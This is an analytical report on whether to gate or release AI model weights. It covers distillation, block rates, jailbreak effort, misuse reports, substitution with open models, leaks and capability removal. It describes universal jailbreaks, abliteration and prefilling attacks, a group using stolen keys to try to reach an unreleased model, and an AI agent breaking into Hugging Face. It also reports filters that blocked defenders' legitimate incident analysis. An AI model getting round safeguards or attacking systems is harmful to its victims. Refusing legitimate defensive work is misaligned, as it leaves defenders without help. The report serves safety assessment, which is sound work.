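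But Moonshot may have put less work into hacking skills. CNAS warns that a developer's own priorities, like distillation, could make a model strong in some areas and weak in others. Timing is another reason for doubt. Fable 5 launched in June and was offline from 12 June to 1 July, and Kimi K3 came out on 16 July. Unless Moonshot had earlier access, it had only a few weeks to collect answers. That could be enough for some late fine-tuning, but hardly for the long pre-training that gives a model most of its general knowledge.

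Relying on filters to keep dangerous skills out of copies also looks risky, because Anthropic's own October post says that Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, distilled the cyber capabilities of leading US models. Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.3 later found ways to attack Firefox from Mozilla's published fixes. Filters may have limited what one company could copy but failed to stop another.

Lambert thinks it is almost impossible to prevent distillation entirely while companies sell API access to their best models. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, is more hopeful that technology can help, according to Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026). The October and November results support Brockman on hidden reasoning, but Lambert still seems right about final answers.

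A provider deciding whether to gate a model needs to know how much sooner copying would bring a comparable open model, not how much of China's progress comes from copying. In the earlier worked example, gating gained 5 units a month for five months. If copying made the open model arrive two months sooner, the gain would fall from 25 units to 15. Defences that prevented this would be worth up to 10 units, minus the burden they put on honest customers.

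## Judging whether the closed endpoint reduces misuse

Honest users lose something every month a model stays gated, so a provider needs to check whether gating is reducing misuse. The easiest figure to get is the block rate, the share of misuse attempts that the endpoint stops. But people who are refused can take the same request to another model, so a 90% block rate may reduce harm by less than 90%.

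### Why a high block rate is not enough

In an invented example, 100 people each try once to misuse an endpoint, and each would do one unit of harm with the model's full help. The endpoint stops 90 of them. Of those 90, 30 give up and 60 move to an open model that is half as useful to them. The ten who got through do 10 units of harm and the 60 who moved do 30, so total harm falls from 100 units to 40, a 60% reduction, even though the endpoint stopped 90% of the attempts.

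In general, harm falls by

$$R = b\,(1 - s\,e)$$

Here b is the share of attempts blocked, s is the share of blocked users who switch to another model, and e is how useful that model is to them relative to the closed one. In the example, s is two thirds and e is one half.

| Blocked, out of 100 | Blocked users who switch | How well the other model serves them | Fall in harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0 | Not applicable | 90% |
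| 90 | 60 | Half as well | 60% |
| 99 | 66 | Half as well | 66% |
| 90 | 60 | Nine tenths as well | 36% |
| 90 | 90 | Equally well | 0% |

A filter that blocks 99 of 100 attempts instead of 90 lets through a tenth as many, but it lowers total harm by only six more percentage points if the same share of users switch. The formula also treats all attackers alike. Those with the most to gain are probably the most likely to switch and the ones who would do the most harm. If so, the true reduction is smaller than the formula gives.

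The block rate can also mislead. An attacker who fails 19 times and succeeds on the twentieth try produces a block rate of 95% and still gets what they wanted, so a provider should count people as well as requests. The rate also omits attempts that nobody recognised as misuse. If the endpoint blocked 90 of 100 known attempts but another 50 passed as ordinary traffic, the real rate was 60%. The block rate can also understate the endpoint's effect, because it leaves out people who were deterred from trying by identity checks.

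The most direct test of gating would compare the harm from a model when its weights are closed with the harm when they are published, but nobody can do both with the same model, so an assessor has to estimate the parts separately. Outside tests show how hard the safeguards are to beat, misuse reports show some of what got past them, and tests of open models give a rough value for e. The share who switch, s, is the hardest to estimate.

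### How much work it takes to beat the safeguards

A provider that tests its own filters chooses the attacks, so tests by outsiders are better evidence. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, says that experts posing as attackers found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested from leading companies. The answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

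Every system was eventually jailbroken, so it is more useful to measure how much work that took. On one system, an expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak that got answers about biological misuse. On another, released six months later, getting such answers took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer. Two systems are too few to establish a trend, but the second result shows that determined work on safeguards can make jailbreaking much harder.

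Only the first attacker has to spend seven hours finding the jailbreak. If that person posts it online and 1,000 people use it before the provider fixes it, the average effort is about 25 seconds per person. How quickly a provider fixes a known jailbreak therefore matters about as much as how long an expert takes to find one.

The results also varied widely between providers. Anyone could find basic jailbreaks for some very recent systems, while others took specialists many hours to jailbreak. Defenses against biological misuse were among the strongest, and jailbreaks for other harmful requests were often much easier to find. Some systems answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak. The weaker defenses outside biology are discouraging for the provider of a small distilled model, which is most likely to be misused for spam and fraud.

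More capable models were not reliably safer in a public attack competition, where differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted attack (R² = 0.097). AISI attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to the effort and money companies put into them. A company that distilled a model to save money may not have put much of either into its safeguards.

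Providers still differed in their resistance to jailbreaks in 2026. The Next Web reports that Far.ai, a safety non-profit, discovered hundreds of universal jailbreaks across Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5. Nobody found a universal jailbreak in Anthropic's trials of its newest classifiers. The two tests used different methods, so they don't give a precise ranking, but they show that an assessor can't apply one provider's results to another's endpoint.

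### What detected misuse says about the rest

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. OpenAI and Google publish similar reports, but each company can describe only the misuse it noticed.

Such cases are good evidence that serious misuse gets past an endpoint's safeguards, at least for a while. One French-speaking hacktivist used Claude against 42 political parties, media outlets and related organisations, and broke into at least 14 of them. The campaign ran for a month on API keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. An API key works like a password for software, so the traffic appeared to come from the keys' legitimate owners. Strict identity checks at sign-up would not have stopped this, because the real customers had presumably passed them.

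The cases are much weaker evidence about how common misuse is. Anthropic chose the most notable ones and says they aren't typical. Even a complete count of detected cases would be ambiguous, because it rises both when misuse grows and when detection improves.

The absence of some kinds of misuse is also hard to explain. Only one case, of illicit distillation, involved Claude Fable or Mythos, the company's strongest models. Their stricter safeguards may well be the reason. But Fable was on general sale for little more than two months of the period, and some misuse may have gone unnoticed. Attackers may also have stayed with the weaker Opus and Sonnet models because Fable's filters got in the way, which would be substitution within one company's products.

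A refusal doesn't always end an operation either. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic used Claude to produce propaganda for a local radio station. The operator asked Claude to name real people as militants, to draw the security forces' attention to them. Claude refused, and the operator then attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. The refusal would count as a success in a block rate, and it may have protected someone, but the propaganda continued.

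Anthropic found that operation after a tip from outside investigators. Tips like this offer a way to estimate how much a provider misses. Suppose a provider's own monitoring finds 40 operations in a year. Journalists, police and other companies separately find 20 operations that used the same model, and the provider had already caught 8 of them. If monitoring catches the same share of all operations as it did of those 20, the estimated total is

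$$N = \frac{40 \times 20}{8} = 100$$

The provider would then have missed 60 of an estimated 100 operators. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by marking some and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. The method assumes that the two searches are independent. Careless operators are easier to find in both searches, so the overlap is probably too large and the true total higher than 100. The estimate is still better than assuming that the provider caught everyone.

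Detection also reveals little about the harm that followed. Anthropic can often see an influence operation while someone is still building it, but it can't see what happens after the material is published. One French advertising company used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, and most of those Anthropic identified attracted little visible interest. Anthropic may have acted early enough, or the articles might never have found readers. Either way, the number of articles is a poor measure of harm done or prevented.

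### Where a blocked user can go

A user blocked by a closed endpoint can turn to an open-weight model such as Z.ai's GLM-5.2. SaferAI, a safety non-profit, gave GLM-5.2 tasks in hacking and in dual-use biology, which has both legitimate and harmful uses. The Next Web reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking tests on it.

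CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes how the model responded to hacking requests. US government testers gave it 30 requests with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose, and it refused most of them, even when the testers added a public jailbreak. It refused none of ten tasks that involved building a working attack but had no malicious framing, so an attacker may only need to leave out the reason for a request. In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often than the American models in the test but less often than other Chinese ones. Anyone running the weights can also remove the refusals, so these results show the least help an attacker could expect.

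How useful that help is depends on the task. CAISI's results allow a rough estimate of e:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | GLM-5.2's score as a share of theirs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (building attacks from known flaws) | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 56% and 53% |
| CTF Archive Diamond (hacking challenges) | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 81% and 56% |

CAISI turned off the closed models' outer filters for these tests, so the comparison is suitable for estimating e because it shows how much ability a blocked attacker loses by switching. If the rest of the worked example stays the same, harm falls by 58% when e is 0.53 and by 41% when e is 0.81. This range is only a rough guide, since a model with half the score doesn't necessarily do half the harm.

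Other testers also found that the gap between open and closed models depends on the task. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep found that GLM-5.2 matched leading American models at investigating attacks and finding software flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* covers a wider range of tasks, and the model did best on short, well-defined ones. An attacker looking for one flaw in one program may therefore lose very little by switching to GLM-5.2, while someone planning a long attack on a company network may lose a good deal.

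Any estimate of e also goes out of date quickly. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 two months after GLM-5.2. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that the newer model built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview. That would put e at about 0.89 and the fall in harm at 36%, even though the endpoint's filters had not changed.

GLM-5.2 may even be better at hacking than the small distilled student that refused the request, in which case the student's filters would stop only people who can't or won't switch. There may be quite a few of them, because GLM-5.2 has about 750 billion parameters, so a user has to rent expensive servers or find a company that hosts it.

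### How many blocked users switch

A provider can see that a blocked account has stopped sending requests, but not whether its owner gave up or switched to another model. In one well-documented case, the user who switched was a defender. When an automated AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the company's staff sent records of the attack to closed models for analysis, but the models' filters blocked the requests because the records were full of real attack commands. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days.

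An attacker with similar skills and hardware could presumably switch just as easily. A petty fraudster with neither might give up, so the case doesn't show that most blocked users switch. Another harm of false positives is that they can hinder defenders during a break-in, as the filters did here.

Evidence of harm from open models is thin so far. Nathan Lambert, the researcher who doubts that copying explains China's progress, pointed out on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after Z.ai published its weights. Blanco reports that Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks is reasonable evidence against an immediate wave of them, but a month is short and attacks are hard to trace to a particular model. Hugging Face, for example, could not tell which model its attacker had used, or whether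 it was open or closed.

If serious attacks with GLM-5.3 really are rare, that doesn't show whether gating prevents much harm. Few blocked users may switch to it, in which case closed endpoints prevent most of the harm those users would have done. Or few people may have been trying to do serious harm with these models in the first place, leaving little for gating to prevent. To tell which explanation is right, an assessor would need to know how many serious attempts closed endpoints had stopped, counted by person and by type of attack.

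Even if every attacker eventually switches, gating may delay them. AISI describes an "adaptation buffer", the time between defenders learning of a dangerous ability and attackers being able to use it in practice. The length of this buffer depends partly on the open-weight lag. An assessor should ask how many flaws defenders fixed in that time and how many users installed the fixes, because a four-month delay in which nobody updates anything prevents four months of attacks but leaves people just as exposed afterwards.

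### What harmless answers teach in total

So far, the example assumes that the endpoint's existence does not improve a blocked user's new model, which may be wrong. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) found that training open models on a safeguarded model's harmless answers closed about 40% of the gap in hazardous chemistry ability between the open models and an unrestricted frontier model.

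A filter that checks one output at a time can limit how dangerous each answer is, but not the number of answers or what a model can learn from all of them together. A more accurate filter wouldn't solve this, because each answer is harmless on its own and should pass.

The resulting misuse happens on somebody else's computer, and the provider's records show only a customer asking ordinary questions. An endpoint could therefore have a block rate of 100% and still add to the harm that open models do. The endpoint's answers raise e in the formula.

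The provider can help prevent misuse by limiting how many answers each customer collects and looking for coordinated accounts, as it would to prevent illicit distillation. But nobody knows how many answers on a subject are safe to release, and a strict limit would hurt chemistry teachers and chemical companies. The provider can at least have a trusted laboratory train an open model on a sample of ordinary outputs, then repeat the dangerous-capability tests to measure how much the model learned from them, though another model might learn more.

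### Stolen and leaked weights

Every estimate above depends on the weights staying on the provider's servers. If someone steals them, the filters, records and account bans no longer apply to that copy. The endpoint's block rate can stay at 90% after the theft, because it doesn't count requests the thief runs on the stolen copy. If the weights leak publicly, the provider has no more control over their use than if it had published them.

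Whoever steals the weights gets an unrestricted model, and so does everyone else if the thief posts them online. In 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model online about a week after Meta announced that it would share them with approved researchers. Such a leak does about as much harm as publishing the weights but brings fewer benefits, because hospitals and banks can't safely build products on stolen software.

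Small models are easier to steal. An 8-billion-parameter student stored at two bytes per parameter takes up 16 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Copying it over a connection of 100 megabits a second takes about 21 minutes. Copying a 750-billion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter over the same connection takes nearly 17 hours, which gives the provider much more time to detect the theft with an alarm for unusually large transfers. The provider of a small student therefore needs to rely more on limiting who can reach the file.

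The harm from a leak depends on when it happens. In the earlier worked example, gating prevented 8 units of harm a month for five months, or 40 in total. A public leak after two months would lose the last three months of that benefit, or 24 units. A 10% chance of such a leak therefore reduces the expected benefit of gating by 2.4 units, which is not enough to change that decision. For a model whose misuse could be catastrophic, the same 10% chance could outweigh everything else in the calculation.

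Stolen API keys are a lesser problem than stolen weights, because the filters still check the thief's requests and the provider can cancel the keys. But key thieves may also try to reach unreleased models. One Russian-speaking criminal group stole keys from an AI vendor, attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model. Anthropic reports that every attempt failed and that the group never got into Anthropic's own systems. That is encouraging, but it concerns one group that Anthropic knew about, and the group wanted access to the model, which may not mean it wanted the weights.

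### Figures a provider should publish

An outsider can judge an endpoint only if the provider publishes more than a block rate. The most useful figures would be:

- the number of people who attempted each kind of misuse, how many succeeded after repeated tries, and an estimate of how many attempts went unnoticed
- the hours that outside experts needed to find a universal jailbreak for each kind of misuse, with the model version, the date and the time taken to fix it
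- the false positive rate, both overall and for groups such as security staff and biologists
- the typical time between the start of an operation and its detection, and the share of operations that outsiders found first
- the model's scores on dangerous tasks with its safeguards off, beside those of the best open model that a blocked user could run
- the gain in dangerous abilities when a trusted laboratory trains an open model on the endpoint's ordinary answers
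- the number of customer keys stolen, and any confirmed theft or leak of weights.

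## Releasing the weights later or with abilities removed

A closed endpoint may prevent a lot of misuse in January but very little by June if an equally capable open model has appeared by then. A developer therefore doesn't have to choose permanently between a closed endpoint and open weights. There are several options in between, which can be combined.

| Option | What it buys | What should trigger the next step |
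|---|---|---|
| Delay | Time to fix flaws, build detectors and test the model | Defenders finish specific tasks, or comparable open weights appear |
| Release to selected researchers | Outside tests, including hostile fine-tuning | The researchers find no serious new danger |
| A smaller student | Many everyday benefits, and early evidence of how people misuse it | Little misuse, and acceptable test results for the next model up |
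| Weights without certain abilities | Wide access at lower risk | The abilities stay absent after hostile fine-tuning |

### GPT-2's staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but published only a version with 124 million. The company was worried about fake news, impersonation and spam. It published a 355-million-parameter version in May, a 774-million-parameter version in August and the full model in November.

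Meanwhile, OpenAI shared the larger models with four research groups. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million-parameter version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI gave the full model's only slightly higher score as one reason to release it. Another group showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for a particular ideology. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised the full model's text about 95% of the time, but considered the detector too unreliable to use alone.

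By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The staged release may have helped, but GPT-2 may also have been too weak to be worth misusing. In August, two Brown University students had published their own 1.5-billion-parameter copy, trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing, so for the last few months OpenAI was withholding a model that already had a rough public equivalent. The clearest benefit of the delay was the information that OpenAI and its partners collected at each stage.

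Releasing the smallest version first made sense for GPT-2 because all the versions learned from the same data in the same way, so the smaller ones were reliably weaker. Distillation weakens this link between size and ability. DeepSeek-R1's 32-billion-parameter student came close to R1 in maths with about a twentieth of the parameters. A developer with several students should therefore release them in order of their scores on dangerous tasks, lowest first, while taking into account that the smallest will run on the most computers.

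### What defenders have to do with the time

A delay prevents lasting harm only if somebody uses the time to prepare defenses. If the danger is hacking, someone has to run the model on important software, report the flaws it finds, write fixes and get users to install them. If the danger is phishing, email providers need samples of the student's writing to test their filters, and the developer can supply those on the first day.

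Suppose a fix takes w months to write, and in each month after that, half of the users who still lack it install it. If the developer publishes the weights after D months, the share of users still exposed is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{D-w}$$

With a four-month delay and a fix that is ready after one month, 12.5% of users are still exposed. If nobody starts work on the fix for the first two months, it is ready after three, and 50% of users are still exposed. A developer should therefore recruit defenders before the delay starts.

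Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic launched an initiative of more than $100 million to secure critical software alongside the model. But a developer doesn't control how long its head start lasts. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported in early May that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed AISI's 32-step simulated attack in two of ten runs, compared with three of ten for Mythos Preview. No earlier model had completed it.

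GPT-5.5 was also a closed model, so OpenAI could still block attackers who tried to use it. Defenders had about one month before a second company had a comparable model, and about four months before anyone could download one (GLM-5.3). The four-month figure matters more for a developer planning a delay, though an attacker who can jailbreak a rival's endpoint doesn't have to wait that long.

### Fixed dates and conditional release

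Outsiders can easily check a fixed delay of, say, six months, and customers and defenders can plan around the date. But releasing the weights may be just as dangerous then as it was at the start. Waiting until comparable open models exist avoids this problem, because by then the release adds little to what people can already do.

In the earlier worked example, gating prevented 8 units of harm a month but reduced benefits by 3 units, and a comparable open model was due in five months. If the developer publishes when that model arrives, gating produces a net gain of 25 units. A fixed delay of three months produces 15, because the developer publishes while gating is still worthwhile. A fixed delay of eight months produces 16, because for the last three months users lose the benefits while gating prevents no harm. A fixed date gives the best result only if the developer's forecast of the open-weight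 lag is right, and estimates of that lag vary by several months.

If developers release weights only after others have published comparable models, somebody has to decide what counts as comparable. For a distilled student, this has to include size and running cost as well as test scores. Under this rule, the least cautious developer also sets the date for all the others. If every developer followed it, nobody would publish first, and nobody would get the benefits of open weights at that level of ability.

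A sensible compromise is to schedule reviews of the decision instead of setting a release date. Every two months, for example, the developer could repeat the comparison with open models, check how many users have installed the important fixes, and publish its reasons for waiting or going ahead. This also allows it to release the weights before anyone else does, if defenders are ready.

### Sharing the weights with selected researchers

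Researchers who have the weights can do things that most endpoints prevent, such as fine-tuning away the refusals or studying the model's internal activity. If they find a serious problem, the developer can still fix it, which would not be possible after the weights were public.

The main risk is a leak, as happened with Meta's first LLaMA model, and it grows with the number of recipients. If each has an independent 1% chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak is about 4% with four recipients and 63% with a hundred. A developer can reduce the risk by keeping the weights on its own machines and letting researchers run experiments there. This may limit what they can try, and it lets the developer see what they are doing, but a small student model that fits on a memory stick is hard to protect otherwise.

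Researchers' test results are a good basis for deciding when to release the weights only if the developer agrees in advance what would count as a bad result. The developer should also let the researchers publish their findings, or outsiders will hear only about the tests that went well.

### Filtering the training data

Delay and limited sharing leave the model unchanged, but a developer can also try to build one that never learned the dangerous subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data from which they had removed text about dangerous biology.

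Their filter had two stages. They first used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, then searched the training data for those terms. They kept the documents with fewer than two of these terms, which were more than 90% of the total, and used a small classifier to select which of the rest to remove. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing as training the model. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document the search had flagged, about 8% of the main training data.

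To avoid working with real weapons information, the team tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of related but less hazardous facts. When the team presented each answer separately instead of listing the options together, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not noticeably reduce their general abilities.

O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models resisted the attack for 10,000 training steps, while safeguards added after training typically fail within several hundred. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia text didn't bring the knowledge back either, though it quickly undid one of the best existing safeguards.

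In absolute terms, this is still a small obstacle. The attack took 17 hours on two H200 chips, which would cost about $100 at $3 per chip-hour. O'Brien and colleagues think finding good training text would be harder for an attacker than paying for the computing. The dataset they used and related tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material should be harder to collect. They did not test how much of that material an attacker would need.

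Filtering also failed to stop models from using information supplied in the prompt. When the researchers included the abstract of a relevant paper, the filtered models answered questions about it well. This may not help an attacker much, since a person who can find the paper can also read it, but a model that searches the web and combines many papers could save an attacker a lot of work.

Circuit breaking, which trains a model so that harmful subjects disrupt its internal activity, made the models worse at using supplied text. Combining it with filtering gave the best protection overall, but no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

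Filtering training data seems to work better for removing knowledge than for preventing harmful behavior. Other researchers had filtered out toxic text and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to jailbreak. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents, while a model needs no specialist knowledge to insult someone or try to help with a crime. If so, filtering would do little to stop a student from writing threatening messages or convincing spam.

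The experiments used fairly weak models and covered only one subject, so they can't show how well filtering would work for a strong model. The models were also trained from scratch, while many developers of distilled models start from an existing one. The R1 students began as Qwen and Llama models, and filtering the fine-tuning data doesn't remove what those models had already learned. A developer who does train from scratch has to filter the teacher's text as well as the rest of the training data.

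### Later work on filtering

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) left out text on the unwanted subject and also, at intervals during training, trained the model to get worse at predicting such text. They tested this on medicine with a 1-billion-parameter model. To bring this model up to the level of an unfiltered one, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much medical text as with filtering alone. That is a large improvement, but general medical text is easy to measure and differs from a narrow set of dangerous facts.

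If a developer removes a subject from the only version of a model, vaccine researchers and other legitimate users lose it too. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) proposes offering the public a filtered closed model and giving trusted users the full one. The developer wouldn't have to train twice from scratch, because it could add the missing material to the filtered model later at reasonable cost, though doing so would still be quite expensive for an attacker. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes another approach, which confines the dangerous knowledge to a small part of the model during training. The developer can then delete that part before release and keep a complete copy for trusted users.

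Either approach would suit a distilled model well. The developer could publish the filtered student's weights and keep the complete model behind an endpoint for vetted users.

*Position* (2026) raises a different objection, that the same filters could remove political or historical information. A government could use them to produce models that lack information about a massacre, and such gaps would be harder for users to notice than a refusal. Developers can partly address this by publishing what they removed and why, although too detailed a list would also show an attacker what to put back.

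### Unlearning, then distilling

Filtering the full training data is expensive if the developer has already trained the model. Unlearning, which is further training meant to remove a particular skill, is cheaper. But it usually only hides the skill, and a little fine-tuning brings it back.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) help explain why in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained one small model on English and Korean, and another on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's probabilities on both languages, until the two models' outputs were almost indistinguishable. When they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster, because its weights still held much of its earlier ability in Korean.

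They also trained a new model, starting from random weights, to match the same English-only model. The new model learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. A student that starts from random weights has no hidden knowledge from earlier training, and it can only learn what its teacher's outputs contain.

In practice, a developer won't have a model that was never trained on the dangerous material. Lee and colleagues therefore applied three existing unlearning methods to the bilingual model and distilled each result into a new student. The students resisted relearning much better than the unlearned models, and in some cases nearly as well as a model trained on filtered data. The same was true for a model made to unlearn multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction, although one unlearning method damaged the skills meant to be kept and so produced a weaker student.

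A developer should make the teacher unlearn a dangerous skill before distillation, because leaving dangerous examples out of the distillation data may not be enough. In Hinton and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits, a student learned to recognise threes without training on any, because its teacher's probabilities for images of other digits carried information about threes.

Training a student from random weights takes a lot of computing, so the researchers also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation. They call this method UNDO. It replaces each weight θ with

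$$\theta' = (1-\alpha)\,\theta + \alpha\beta N$$

N is random noise, α controls how much of the old weight to discard, and β controls the amount of noise. For example, with α = 0.6, β = 0.1 and N = 0.5, a weight of 0.8 becomes 0.32 + 0.03 = 0.35. The damaged model then learns to match the undamaged one on ordinary text. A higher α makes the removed ability harder to relearn but lengthens the repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60% to 80% of the computing. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

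UNDO's results were less impressive when Lee and colleagues used it to remove knowledge of dangerous biology and hacking from a real model, Google DeepMind's open Gemma-2-2B. Relearning became harder, but the average score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 4.88%, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. The team thinks the repair was too short, since it used only 0.015% as much text as the model's original training. That is plausible, but confirming it would take a longer repair on a larger budget.

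For a company that already plans to distil its own teacher, applying unlearning to the teacher first adds little to the cost. But the benefit depends on the student's starting point. An existing base model fine-tuned on the unlearned teacher's answers would keep most of its own dangerous knowledge, just as the bilingual model kept its Korean.

### Weights that resist tampering

Some researchers have instead tried to train weights that are hard to modify. TAR, a well-known method from 2024, simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the weights so that the attacks fail. O'Brien and colleagues left it out of their experiments because it took a lot of compute and was delicate. In earlier tests by other researchers, it had limited success against fine-tuning and made the model less fluent.

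An attacker may not need to fine-tune the model. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) examines two simpler methods. In abliteration, the attacker finds the pattern of internal activity that goes with refusing and removes it. In prefilling, the attacker writes the first words of a compliant answer and lets the model continue. Both can work against safeguards that leave the harmful knowledge in the weights. The paper proposes including abliteration in the defensive training, which made both abliteration and fine-tuning attacks less successful. It still recommends testing any safeguard against simple attacks as well as fine-tuning.

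Unlearning without distillation has also seen some progress. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) compared models with and without its new method when they had forgotten roughly the same amount. After an attack, the models with the new method had recovered less of what they had forgotten. This comparison is fairer than many, because a model that has forgotten more to begin with can look more robust than it is.

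*TamperBench* (2026) reports that researchers use different attacks, assumptions and measures, so it is hard to tell which defence is best. The paper offers a common set of tests and applies nine attacks to 21 open-weight models. A developer who plans to rely on missing abilities should test its own student against at least fine-tuning, abliteration, prefilling and supplied documents before publishing it. If any of these restores an ability with little effort, the developer should treat the student as still having that ability.

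### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro after a short delay. It began serving the model through its own apps and endpoint on 24 October 2026, promised the weights by 4 November, and published them that month. Moonshot said it had removed cybersecurity data from the training data but kept general coding tasks, so that the open weights would be less useful for hacking.

According to Moonshot's account, summarised in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company noticed that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws during training, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Moonshot traced the skill to security material in the general data used midway through training and to security tasks in the later reinforcement learning, and removed both.

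This was a much more limited step than the filtering in *Deep Ignorance*. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so it probably kept whatever K3 had learned about security in its original training. We therefore can't judge from this case how well filtering from the start would work for hacking.

Moonshot measured the effect by comparing the released model with a similar version trained without the removal. For each task, each model had three attempts to build a working attack on a recently disclosed flaw in a program such as the Linux kernel. The unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released one 81.0%. The failure rate doubled, but an attacker could make up much of the difference by trying more times. If every task were equally hard and each attempt independent, the released model would solve about 94% in five attempts.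 The true figure is probably lower, because tasks vary in difficulty and some may have become impossible for the released model.

AISI's tests, published on 8 December, used simulated company networks instead. AISI found that Kimi K3.1 Pro performed comparably to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on three new networks, and called Kimi the first open-weight model at this level. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) gives the details.

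| Simulated network | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life (starts inside a small company network with antivirus) | Completed 3 of 10 runs, reaching step 20 of 23 on average | Completed 2 of 10 runs, reaching step 19 on average |
| Doing Life Advanced (starts outside, with better-protected machines) | Completed 1 of 10 runs | Reached step 21 of 23 at best |
| Zero Energy (no planted way in) | Completed none of 12 runs | Completed none of 12 runs |

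A successful run with Kimi cost about $42. Kimi refused none of the tasks, and AISI didn't need to jailbreak or modify it. By contrast, AISI had to test Mythos 5 with its safeguards switched off. Removing training data evidently hadn't taught Kimi to refuse, and Moonshot's own endpoint hadn't stopped the attacks either. So an ordinary attacker would have found Kimi far more useful than Mythos 5, even though the two models had similar abilities.

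The scores are rough because there were so few runs. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%, and AISI accepts that there could be modest differences between the models. The networks also had no active defenders, and two of the three contained planted weaknesses.

The results still suggest that hacking skills are harder to remove than specialist biology knowledge. Attacking a network and repairing software both require a model to read code, run commands, interpret error messages and change its plan when something fails. Deleting every article about computer break-ins from the training data leaves most of this ability intact, and deleting enough ordinary programming data to remove it would ruin the model as a coding assistant. Filtering may work better for narrower knowledge, such as how to exploit one unusual type of flaw.

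AISI's tests don't show how much the removal achieved, because they didn't include the unfiltered version. That version might have done about as well on the networks, or it might have completed most of the runs. Moonshot's comparison includes both versions, but it comes from the company's own benchmark and measures the ability to build attacks on single programs, which AISI didn't test this time. Neither result shows how quickly someone could restore the lost skill by fine-tuning the published weights.

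The delay was also too short to help defenders much. The weights were promised eleven days after launch, and AISI's results came out after the weights were public. Moonshot justified the release by saying that the model was less capable than closed models that had been available for at least three months. By that standard the release looks reasonable, since Mythos 5 was about four and a half months older. But if Moonshot had waited for comparable open weights, it would still have been waiting in December.

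Moonshot could settle some of these questions by giving AISI the unfiltered version to run on the same networks. For its next model, it could do this while the weights are still closed, and also have AISI fine-tune the filtered version on public hacking exercises. If the filtered version did much worse than the unfiltered one and stayed worse after fine-tuning, Moonshot would have a far better reason to publish the filtered version.
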